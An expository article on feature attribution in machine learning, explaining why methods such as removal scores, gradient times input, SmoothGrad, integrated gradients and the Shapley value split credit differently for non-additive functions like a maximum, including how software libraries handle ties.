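# Feature attribution and the problem of splitting credit in non-additive functions such as max

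## What an attribution is and why a maximum is hard to split

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a share of the credit for it. The model might compute a credit score from a loan applicant's income and debts, or use a photograph's pixels to compute the probability that it shows a boat. If the model adds up separate effects, the shares are obvious. Many models combine their inputs in other ways, such as by passing on only the largest, and then methods that all look reasonable give different shares. This disagreement is common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

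A model is a function f, and its input is x = (x₁, …, x_d). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each xᵢ, relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents "nothing present", and the attribution explains the change from f(x′) to f(x). They argue for using a baseline because people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what happens in its absence. They use an all-black image as the baseline for a network that recognizes objects. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use zeros for handwritten digits and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences.

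The choice of baseline can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey take the product x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1, and two standard methods both give each input one half. From a baseline of (1, 0), the output also rises from 0 to 1, but the second input gets all the credit because only it has moved. Both answers are valid because they explain changes from different baselines.

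Developers use attributions to find faults in models, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. Attributions also matter in finance. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on regulation, cites a survey of UK financial firms in which SHAP was among the most widely used explanation tools. SHAP is an attribution method built on the Shapley value from game theory. In the United States, a lender who turns down an application must disclose the principal reasons, and the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance agency, requires that those reasons accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

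### Additive functions and four requirements

An additive function is a sum of separate terms, each depending on one input only:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)

*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) uses the example of a company whose total profit comes from independent divisions. Each division's contribution is clearly its own profit. In general, when a function is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, input i gets the change in its own term, gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ).

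Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a linear model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000. An attribution measures these contributions, whereas the slope of the function measures the effect of an extra dollar, which adds more in the second investment. The five methods they compare all give the same shares on a linear model.

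A more general argument needs requirements that an attribution should meet, and four are common. Here φᵢ is input i's share of the credit, and the value function v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest are at the baseline. Setting an input to its baseline is one way to leave it out, and other ways can give different shares.

- Completeness: the shares add up to the change in output, φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′). The same requirement goes by the names efficiency, local accuracy and summation-to-delta.
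- Dummy: an input that the function ignores gets zero. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S, then φᵢ = 0.
- Symmetry: interchangeable inputs get equal shares. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares. In symbols, φ(a·f + b·g) = a·φ(f) + b·φ(g).

Three of these requirements, completeness, dummy and linearity, determine the shares for any additive function. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove the main step, which concerns a function that depends on only one input. Dummy gives every other input zero, so completeness assigns the whole change in output to that one input. An additive function is a sum of such one-input functions and a constant, so by linearity its shares are the sums of theirs. All methods that meet the three requirements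 therefore give the same shares on an additive function. A method that uses only the slope at x can still go wrong when one of the terms is curved or has flattened out.

There is less agreement on how much weight the requirements deserve. Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness when the output's numeric value matters, as with an insurance premium. In *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) find symmetry and dummy easy to justify, but additivity, the core of linearity, harder. Taimeskhanov and Garreau, by contrast, consider completeness and dummy too restrictive together and keep only linearity. The choice of requirements can change the shares substantially for a maximum, where the effect of one input depends on the others, but would change them little for an additive function.

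The name for that dependence is interaction. For two inputs its size is

v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

The interaction between inputs 1 and 2 is the effect of input 1 when input 2 is present, v(1,2) − v(2), minus its effect when input 2 is absent, v(1) − v(none). Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, call this a discrete derivative and extend it to larger sets of inputs. The interaction is zero for an additive function. When it is not zero, input 1 has no single effect, and measuring one requires fixing the value of input 2 or averaging over it. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) also makes this point.

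### The 5-4-0 example

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, reports a study in which 52 people divided credit among three men in a story. The men earn money according to the best score any of them achieves. The first gets 5 questions right, the second 4 and the third none, so the profit is $5. As a function, the profit is the maximum of three inputs worth 5, 4 and 0, each with a baseline of zero.

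The simplest approach is to change one input at a time, which can be done in two ways. The first is to start from the full set and remove each input alone, which gives input i the score v(all) − v(all except i). Removing the 5 lowers the maximum from 5 to 4, while removing either the 4 or the 0 leaves it at 5. The scores are therefore 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1.

Alternatively, we can start with no inputs and add each one alone, giving input i a score of v(i) − v(none). The scores are 5, 4 and 0, which sum to 9. The output is 5, so neither set of scores is complete.

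Both tests are used in practice. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove inputs and how they summarize the result. Occlusion, which blanks out parts of an image, removes one input at a time, as do permutation tests and feature ablation. Adding one at a time is rarer, and the only case in the paper's list is judging each input by how well it predicts alone. Both tests are attractive because they need only about one evaluation per input, while several of the alternatives need, in principle, an evaluation for every subset of inputs.

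The interaction between the 5 and the 4 is 5 − 5 − 4 + 0 = −4. When exactly two inputs matter, the removal scores always sum to the change in output plus the interaction, here 5 − 4 = 1, and the adding scores sum to the change minus the interaction, here 5 + 4 = 9. The sums differ because removal counts the overlap between the two men for neither of them, while adding counts it for both. Both tests satisfy dummy, symmetry and linearity. They fail only completeness, and they miss it by exactly the size of the interaction, which is what makes the function non-additive.

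No list of three shares can be added up to predict the effect of removing every group of inputs. Removing the 5 alone lowers the maximum by 1, removing the 4 alone doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 5, but shares of 1 and 0 don't sum to 5. Ancona and colleagues make the general point that one number per input leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions. Three inputs have eight subsets, each with its own output, and an attribution has to compress them into three shares.

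If the inputs are instead 5, 5 and 0, all three removal scores are zero, because removing any one input leaves at least one 5. These scores would suggest that no input mattered, even though the output went from 0 to 5. They can't be rescaled to add up to 5, because any multiple of zero is still zero. The adding scores are now 5, 5 and 0, which add up to twice the output.

The same thing happens outside toy examples, to varying degrees. In a synthetic forecasting test in *TempShap* (2026), two inputs are equally noisy copies of one signal that drives the target. Leave-one-out scores, another name for removal scores, give the pair about half of its joint value. The credit is presumably above zero because two noisy copies are somewhat better than one. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which divides credit among cooperating language-model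 agents, includes a test where every agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so every removal score is zero.

### Other functions with the same difficulty

A maximum is the clearest example of this problem. The table applies both one-at-a-time tests to several two-input functions, using a baseline of zero.

| Output | Inputs | Change in output | Removing each alone | Adding each alone | Interaction |
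|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5, 4 | 9 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 0 |
| Maximum | 5, 4 | 5 | 1, 0 | 5, 4 | −4 |
| Maximum | 5, 5 | 5 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | −5 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Sum capped at 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Minimum | 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | +1 |
| Product | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | +1 |

The capped sum is a saturating function, meaning that its output stops changing once its inputs are large enough. Shrikumar and colleagues show the problem this causes with a small network of this kind. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero. The minimum and the product have the opposite problem. Each input has no effect without the other, so adding each input on its own gives neither any credit, while removing each on its own gives both credit for the whole output, which counts it twice.

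Steps like these are common in real models. Image networks often contain max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Lundberg and Lee describe max pooling as an open problem for DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), widely used in neural networks, is also a maximum, since it outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. Attention, the step by which a language model uses information from earlier words, can come close to selecting a single word. The model scores the earlier words and converts the scores into weights that sum to one, so if one score is far above the others, its word gets nearly all the weight.

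Decision thresholds mix both kinds of interaction. Acharya and de Raaij describe a parliament of six seats in which three parties hold 3, 2 and 1, and a bill needs four votes. To pass, a bill needs the largest party and at least one of the smaller ones. If all three vote in favour, removing one party at a time gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, and adding one at a time gives 0, 0 and 0. A lending model with a cut-off score has the same structure. An applicant might have two faults, each enough for a refusal on its own, and a removal test would then list neither as a reason for the refusal.

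### Whether shares exist, hold steady and name a cause

People tend to confuse three complaints about attributions. One is that the shares of credit may not exist. A maximum has no gradient where its largest inputs are tied, so a method that relies on the gradient has no definite value there.

Even when the shares exist, they may also be unstable. To prevent this, Sarpong and Commey require that, for some fixed number L, moving the input by a given distance moves the attribution by at most L times that distance. Explanation tools do not reliably meet this requirement. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list as a known limitation of these tools that small changes in the data can lead to drastically different explanations.

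The remaining complaint is that people want to read the shares as causal effects, which they may not be. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effect, meaning how the prediction would change if someone intervened on an input from outside. They argue that most methods measure causal effect only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

An attribution can do well on two of these criteria and badly on the last. The removal scores of a maximum exist at every point, including ties. They are also stable, since the first input's score falls from 1 to 0 without a jump as the second input rises from 4 to 5. But when the inputs are 5, 5 and 0, every score is zero even though the output is 5. This is a version of an old philosophical puzzle about causes that back each other up.

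## Gradients of a maximum and what happens at a tie

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in the inputs, whereas removal scores measure the effect of taking an input away. It is the list of slopes (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d), where each slope is the rate at which the output changes as one input moves and the others stay fixed. Gradients take little compute because a single backward pass through a network gives the slopes for every input. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers using image classifiers compute the slope of a class's score with respect to each pixel and plot the result as a "sensitivity map".

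A slope is not a share of the credit, as the example of the two investments showed. The usual remedy is gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the input's value. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point, since people who debug linear models already look at each coefficient times its feature value. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it implies a baseline of zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that, as a side effect, an input of 0 can never get credit. If black pixels have the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball.

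In the 5-4-0 example, raising the 5 slightly raises the maximum by the same amount, while small changes to the 4 or the 0 don't change it. The gradient is therefore (1, 0, 0), and gradient times input gives (5, 0, 0). Unlike the scores from removing or adding one input at a time, these shares add up to the output, because multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies their maximum by the same number. By Euler's theorem, the gradient-times-input shares of any function that scales this way sum to the output wherever the gradient exists.

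The man who scored 4 gets nothing, although the profit would have been $4 without the winner. The shares are also unstable. With scores of 5 and 4.99, the first man gets all the credit, and with 5 and 5.01, the second does. A change of 0.02 in one score moves the whole $5 from one man to the other. An even smaller change could do the same, so no fixed limit L can bound how fast the shares change with the scores.

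### Flat regions and thresholds

Gradient times input loses completeness once constants enter the function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which is saturation. The output has changed by 1, and x is the only input that could have changed it, but the slope at x = 2 is zero and so is the attribution. The function is the same as min(x, 1). Beyond x = 1 the constant determines the output, and credit that goes to a constant does not appear in a list of credits for inputs.

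Shrikumar and colleagues describe a related fault at a threshold. The function ReLU(x − 10) is zero until x reaches 10. Just above that point, at x = 10 + ε, the output is only ε, but gradient times input gives x a credit of 10 + ε and the constant a credit of −10. The credit for x therefore jumps from 0 to 10 at the threshold, although the output is continuous there.

### Why there is no gradient at a tie

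Suppose the inputs are 5, 5 and 0. Raising the first input raises the maximum by the same amount. Lowering it has no effect, because the second input is still 5. The slope is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, so the gradient does not exist.

Mathematicians replace the missing gradient with a set of candidates called the subdifferential. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, gives the general construction, due to Frank Clarke: take the gradients at nearby points where they exist, find their limits as those points approach the tie, and include every weighted average of the limits. Near (5, 5, 0), the gradient is (1, 0, 0) if the first input is ahead and (0, 1, 0) if the second is. The subdifferential is therefore every list of the form

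(λ, 1 − λ, 0), with λ between 0 and 1.

Multiplying by the inputs gives shares of 5λ, 5(1 − λ) and 0. These sum to 5 for every λ, so completeness does not determine λ. The two men are interchangeable, so symmetry requires λ = 1/2, which gives each of them half.

Symmetry does not always determine how to split the credit at a tie. Consider max(x₁, x₂ + x₃) at the point (2, 1, 1), where one person's score of 2 ties with the combined score of two others. The second and third inputs must get equal shares, but the first is not interchangeable with either. The possible shares are 2λ, 1 − λ and 1 − λ. Completeness and symmetry allow both λ = 1/2, which gives each side of the tie half of the credit, and λ = 1/3, which gives each person a third of it.

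### What software returns

Machine-learning libraries return a gradient at a tie anyway, usually without a warning. They use automatic differentiation, which stores a slope rule for each elementary operation and combines the slopes with the chain rule. If an operation has a kink, its rule must include a value for the slope there. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, report that the standard slope for ReLU at zero is 0, including in the TensorFlow and PyTorch libraries. The documentation for the JAX library gives the same value. Any number from 0 to 1 would be just as valid.

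This convention makes the split depend on how a programmer writes the maximum. Here are three formulas for max(a, b), with the slopes for a and b that automatic differentiation returns when a = b:

- ReLU(a − b) + b gives (0, 1), because the ReLU term has a slope of 0 and only the separate b counts.
- ReLU(b − a) + a gives (1, 0) for the same reason.
- (a + b + |a − b|)/2 gives (1/2, 1/2), if the slope of the absolute value at zero is 0.

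If two men both score 5, the first formula gives the whole $5 to the second man, the second formula gives it to the first man, and the third splits it equally. The first formula appears in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025), which uses it to rewrite networks that contain maxima as networks that contain only ReLUs. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution to depend only on the function, not on its implementation, and they argue that gradients meet this requirement. They are right wherever the gradient exists, but at a tie it doesn't, and the number a library returns depends on how the program computes the maximum.

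Built-in maximum functions differ too, even within one library. PyTorch's *torch.amax* divides the gradient evenly among tied entries, according to its documentation. PyTorch's *torch.max* does the same when it finds the largest entry of a whole table. When it works along one dimension, such as within each row, it also returns the position of the maximum, and the whole gradient goes to that position. If several entries tie, it picks the first. An answer in the forum thread *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1* shows that Python's own max function, applied to a PyTorch list of two ones, gives a gradient of (1, 0), while *torch.max* gives (0.5, 0.5).

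PyTorch also has a function, torch.maximum(x, a), that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to x is 0.5 when x equals a, as a user reports in *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*. With a = 0, this is the same function as ReLU, but ReLU's gradient at zero in PyTorch is 0.

PaddlePaddle, another machine-learning library, has a *max* function whose slopes at a tie fall outside the subdifferential. In an example from the documentation for its *amax* function, five entries tie at 0.9. *amax* gives each a slope of 0.2, but *max* gives each a slope of 1. With *max*, gradient times input would assign 4.5 units of credit for an output of 0.9. For two men who both score 5, it would give each $5, the same as the scores from adding each man alone. The JAX reference entries for the larger of two values and the largest value in an array give no rule for ties.

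### How often ties happen

If inputs could be any real numbers, exact ties would have probability zero for most distributions. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so ties can occur. A 16-bit number, for example, can take at most 65,536 values. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021) tested how much the value chosen for ReLU's slope at zero affects the gradients used in training. The differences were systematic at 16 bits, considerable about half of the time at 32 bits, and absent at 64 bits.

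They also found that a slope of 0 led to much better accuracy than a slope of 1 on ImageNet, a large image collection, though from only two runs. But Boustany reports that in a 2023 erratum, the same researchers found a considerably smaller effect on training.

Boustany ran a similar test on max pooling. Libraries normally send the gradient to the first of the tied entries in a patch. Boustany compared this rule with an even split on the image network VGG11, using 1,000 random weight settings. Every setting produced some differences above a threshold meant to screen out rounding errors at 16 and 32 bits, but none did at 64 bits. The differences affected all batches of images at 16 bits and about 47% at 32 bits. Neither rule made training noticeably worse, but Boustany recommends the even split because it keeps the gradients small.

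Lee and colleagues prove that automatic differentiation returns the true gradient wherever one exists if every neuron has its own bias, an adjustable constant added to its input. At a kink, it returns a member of Clarke's subdifferential. Without those biases, it can return the wrong gradient even where there is no kink. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation with the usual convention gives 0 at x = 0. The theorem covers activation functions that act on one number at a time, and Lee and colleagues caution that it may not apply to others, which would include max pooling.

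All of this work concerns the slopes for a network's weights, because training uses those. Attributions use the slopes for the inputs, and a tie can affect one and not the other. In one of Boustany's examples, a patch has four identical pixels worth 1.4, each multiplied by a weight t. If t is positive, the maximum is 1.4t, and its slope for the weight is 1.4 whichever pixel the tie rule picks. But the slopes for the pixels depend on the rule. They are (t, 0, 0, 0) if it picks the first pixel and t/4 each if it splits the slope evenly. Identical neighbouring pixels are common in images with plain backgrounds, so tests on weights probably understate how much tie rules affect sensitivity maps.

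Some common ties are harmless. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a pooling patch that follows a ReLU layer may contain only zeros. If the numbers that went into the ReLU were all negative, its slope is zero at each of them, and no credit reaches the inputs whichever entry the pooling layer selects.

### Replacing the maximum with a smooth function

Near-ties are a more common problem than exact ones. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a very short distance, so that the first and last versions looked identical to a person and the network classified every version correctly. The slopes for a single pixel still changed sharply along the way. One response is to replace the maximum with a smooth function that is close to it, and the standard choice is log-sum-exp:

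M(x) = (1/β) · log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βx_d))

The number β sets the sharpness. M is never below the maximum, and never above it by more than (log d)/β, so it approaches the maximum as β grows. The slope for input i is

e^(βxᵢ) / (e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βx_d))

These slopes are called softmax weights. They are positive and sum to 1, so they divide the credit among all the inputs instead of giving it all to the largest. For inputs of 5, 4 and 0 and a sharpness of 1, the weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. At a sharpness of 10, the first input gets more than 0.9999, and the second would have to rise to 4.9 to get 0.27 again.

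The attribution is now for a slightly different function, the smoothed maximum. At a sharpness of β = 1, the smoothed maximum of 5, 4 and 0 is 5.32, and its value at the zero baseline is 1.10, a change of 4.22. Gradient times input gives 3.64, 1.07 and 0, which sum to 4.71 rather than 4.22, so completeness fails. A larger β reduces the error but brings back the instability. With two inputs, the slope for the larger one can change by as much as β/4 for each unit that an input moves.

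Softjax, a library of smooth substitutes for JAX functions, can leave ReLU's output unchanged while using a smooth function's slopes in the backward pass. This helps in training, where neurons can get stuck in the flat part of ReLU. But an attribution computed this way uses the slopes of a different function from the one that produced the output.

Smoothing removes some of the dependence on how the maximum is programmed. The smooth counterpart of ReLU is softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)). Substituting it into either ReLU(a − b) + b or ReLU(b − a) + a gives the log-sum-exp of a and b, whose slopes with respect to a and b are both one half at a tie.

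It would be a mistake to conclude that the even split is built into the maximum. Put a positive weight on each term:

M_w(x) = (1/β) · log(w₁e^(βx₁) + … + w_d e^(βx_d))

A weight has the same effect as adding (log wᵢ)/β to its input. This term shrinks to zero as β grows, so this function also converges to the maximum. At a tie between the first two inputs, their slopes converge to w₁/(w₁ + w₂) and w₂/(w₁ + w₂). Choosing equal weights gives the even split, weights of 3 and 1 give 0.75 and 0.25, and other weights can give any other split in which both shares are positive.

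### Averaging gradients over noise

SmoothGrad leaves the model as it is and averages its gradients at many noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + noiseₖ)

For a maximum, the largest input in each noisy copy has a slope of 1 and the others have slopes of 0, so SmoothGrad's average estimates each input's probability of being the largest after noise is added. In the 5-4-0 example, independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.76, 0.24 and nearly 0. If the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with scale 1/β, the probabilities are exactly the softmax weights.

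The amount of noise matters a good deal. Smilkov and colleagues found that a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of input values usually worked well. For values from 0 to 5, that is a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1. The second man's chance of winning is 0.08 at 0.5 and 0.24 at 1.

At a two-way tie, independent Gaussian noise gives each input half the credit. With three tied inputs, the split depends on how much noise each one gets. If one gets far more than the others, it wins about half of the time and the other two about a quarter each. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible improvement beyond 50 noisy copies, but with 50 copies the estimate of a true share of one half has a standard error of 0.07, so sampling error will often give two tied inputs visibly different scores.

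The evidence that SmoothGrad gives better explanations is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients. They had no correct answers to compare with, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw map might be what the network uses. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that noise can also push inputs outside their valid range, for instance by making a pixel darker than black, and attributes up to 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map to such samples.

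Averaging does little for saturation. In the earlier example, where f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and the input is 2, the output rises by 1 as x rises from 0 to 2, and all of that change happens before x reaches 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 puts only about 2% of the copies below 1, so multiplying the averaged gradient by the input gives x a credit of only about 0.05.

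## Integrated gradients and other path methods

SmoothGrad misses most of the credit in a saturated function because it samples slopes only near the input, where the output has already stopped rising. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. Input i's share is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

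where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for input i along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance that input i moves.

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x gets a credit of 1, which is the whole change in output. For the threshold function ReLU(x − 10), with the same baseline and an input of 10 + ε, the slope is 1 only on the last stretch of the line, which has length ε. The credit is therefore ε, again the whole change in output, whereas gradient times input gave 10 + ε.

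### Why the shares add up

All the inputs move together along the line. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

d/dt f(x′ + t(x − x′)) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the shares. The shares therefore sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

The argument requires the function to have a gradient along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that it has one at almost every point of the input space. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. A line has no volume in a space of two or more dimensions, so the function can meet this assumption and still have no gradient anywhere on the line. Their corrected theorem requires a limit on how fast the function can change and a gradient at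 almost every point of the line.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They advise users to compare the total of the shares with the change in output, and to add points if the two differ.

The formula comes from a 1974 book by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and economists use it to divide the cost of a joint project. In that application, x lists the participants' demands and f(x) is the cost of meeting them all. Each participant pays a price per unit equal to the marginal cost averaged over a path on which all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels.

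### The 5-4-0 example

With a zero baseline, the line to (5, 4, 0) consists of the points (5t, 4t, 0). The first input is the largest at every point after the start, so the slopes are (1, 0, 0) all along the line and the shares are (5, 0, 0), the same as with gradient times input. Multiplying all the inputs by a positive number does not change which one is largest, so the slopes of a maximum are constant along any line from zero, and averaging them has no effect.

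Averaging does matter if the lead changes along the path. Suppose the second man's baseline is 3 instead of 0. The line is now (5t, 3 + t, 0), and the first man's value overtakes the second's at t = 3/4, when both are 3.75. The second man gets credit for the rise from 3 to 3.75, and the first man for the rise from 3.75 to 5. Their shares are 0.75 and 1.25, which add up to the change of 2. The tie occurs at only one point on the line, so it does not affect the integral.

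### When the whole line is a tie

For max(a, b), a and b are equal at every point on the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this example to show that integrated gradients may not exist, since the slopes it would average are undefined wherever a and b tie. The same problem arises for the max of three inputs with values 5, 5 and 0.

When the inputs to max are tied, software still returns a gradient, using the library's tie rule. Two equal inputs with equal baselines stay equal at every step, so that rule determines the whole split. If two men both score 5, the $5 can go to either man or be shared equally, depending on how the program computes the maximum, and all of these splits satisfy completeness. Identical neighbouring pixels also stay identical at every step from a black baseline, so plain backgrounds can produce such ties in a real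 image network.

When the two scores are nearly tied at 5, the shares are defined but as unstable as those of gradient times input, because a tiny change in one score can move the whole $5 from one man to the other. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, prove that the shares can jump like this in a network containing maxima. Their example is |a − b|, which is the maximum of a − b and b − a, with a zero baseline. If a is 1, the share of a is −1 when b is slightly more than 1 and +1 when b is slightly less than 1, although the output is almost zero in both cases.

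They also prove that the shares are stable if the gradient is. Suppose the slope for input i never exceeds M in size, the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and input i has a range of width r. Then input i's share changes by at most M + rL/2 per unit of distance. For log-sum-exp, the smooth version of the maximum, M is 1 and L is at most β/2, where β is the sharpness. With scores from 0 to 5, the bound is 1 + 1.25β, which grows without limit as β increases and the smooth function approaches the maximum.

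### What smoothing can and cannot settle

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that smoothing a network usually has little effect on its integrated gradients. They replace every ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it. As the sharpness of the softplus grows, the smoothed network's shares converge to the original network's, provided that almost all of the straight line from baseline to input lies in a region where the original network is smooth and the smoothed gradients converge to the original ones. This region fills the input space except for a set of zero volume, so for a given baseline almost every input meets the condition. For max(a, b), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does not meet the condition because it lies entirely outside the region.

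The smoothed shares have a limit in this case too. With softplus, the slopes for a and b are both one half at every tie, whatever the sharpness, so they are one half along the whole line and each input gets exactly half the credit.

This even split comes from the symmetry of softplus rather than from the maximum, which has no partial derivatives on this line. Replacing softplus with (1/β)·log(1 + 3e^(βz)), which also converges to ReLU as β grows, gives shares of 3/4 for a and 1/4 for b at every β.

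Requiring equal shares for interchangeable inputs would rule out the 3:1 split. But it would not determine the split for max(x₁, x₂ + x₃) at (2, 1, 1), where the two arguments of max are again equal along the whole line from zero.

### Other paths and the Shapley value

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. For any path γ(t) between them, the share of input i is

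φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which input i moves. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. The chain-rule argument works for every path, so all path methods are complete where the gradient exists along almost all of the path. They also satisfy dummy and linearity.

For a maximum, the split depends heavily on the path. In the 5-4-0 example, one path raises the second man's score from 0 to some number s, then the first man's from 0 to 5, and finally the second man's from s to 4. The second man gets s, the first man gets 5 − s, and the last step adds nothing. Since s can be any number from 0 to 4, path methods can produce any split from (5, 0, 0) to (1, 4, 0).

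Some paths move one input at a time, all the way from its baseline to its actual value, along the edges of the box that has the baseline and the actual input at opposite corners. With n inputs there are n! such paths, one for each order, and the average of their attributions is the Shapley value. In the example, moving the first man's score before the second's gives (5, 0, 0), and the reverse order gives (1, 4, 0). The third man's score never moves, so his place in the order doesn't matter and the average is (3, 2, 0).

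Edge paths also give well-defined attributions when the scores tie, because neither path runs along the line where the scores are equal. With scores of 5 and 5, the two orders give (5, 0) and (0, 5), which average to (2.5, 2.5).

A single path can also give 2.5 each here, by raising the second score to 2.5, then the first to 5, then the second to 5. But the same path treats interchangeable inputs unequally for other functions. For a·b·(a + b), it gives the first input 93.75 and the second 156.25. Lerma and Lucas study paths on which every input moves steadily towards its actual value. They prove that if two inputs have the same baseline and the same actual value, such a path gives them equal shares for every symmetric function only if it keeps them equal at every point. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a variant that adapts its path to the model to reduce noise, gives the same condition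 for equal shares. But the maximum of two inputs has no gradient exactly where the inputs are equal. A method that uses one such path must therefore either give interchangeable inputs unequal shares for some functions or fail when a maximum is tied.

### Does credit depend on what happens between the corners?

Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the average over edge paths on min(x₁, x₂), using a zero baseline and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives (1, 0). On an edge path, the minimum stays at zero until the second move, so the input that moves last gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives (1/2, 1/2). They write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The argument for (1, 0) is that only x₁ limits the output at the actual input, while the argument for (1/2,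 1/2) is that neither input alone could have raised the output from zero.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" raises practical objections to the Shapley value. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so even one path that changes a single pixel at a time takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with 20 to 300 for the straight line. Such paths also pass through mixtures of the image and the baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

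A product with unequal powers shows the disagreement more sharply. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider

f(x) = (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰ · (x₂ − x′₂)

where each input is 2 above its baseline, so the output is 2¹⁰¹. On the straight line, the slope for x₁ is 100 times the slope for x₂ at every point, and integrated gradients splits the credit 100:1. The Shapley value splits it equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have moved. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split naive, given the structure of the function.

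However, the Shapley value uses only the corners of the box, where each input is either at its baseline or at its actual value. There, the output is nonzero only when both inputs are at their actual values, whatever the powers. The disagreement is about whether credit should depend on the function's behaviour between the corners. If it does, it also depends on how people measure the inputs. Integrated gradients gives the same shares in Fahrenheit and Celsius, since the conversion only rescales and shifts the numbers. But if the model took z = (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰ as its first input, the same output would be z · (x₂ − x′₂), and integrated gradients would split it equally, as the Shapley value does in both cases.

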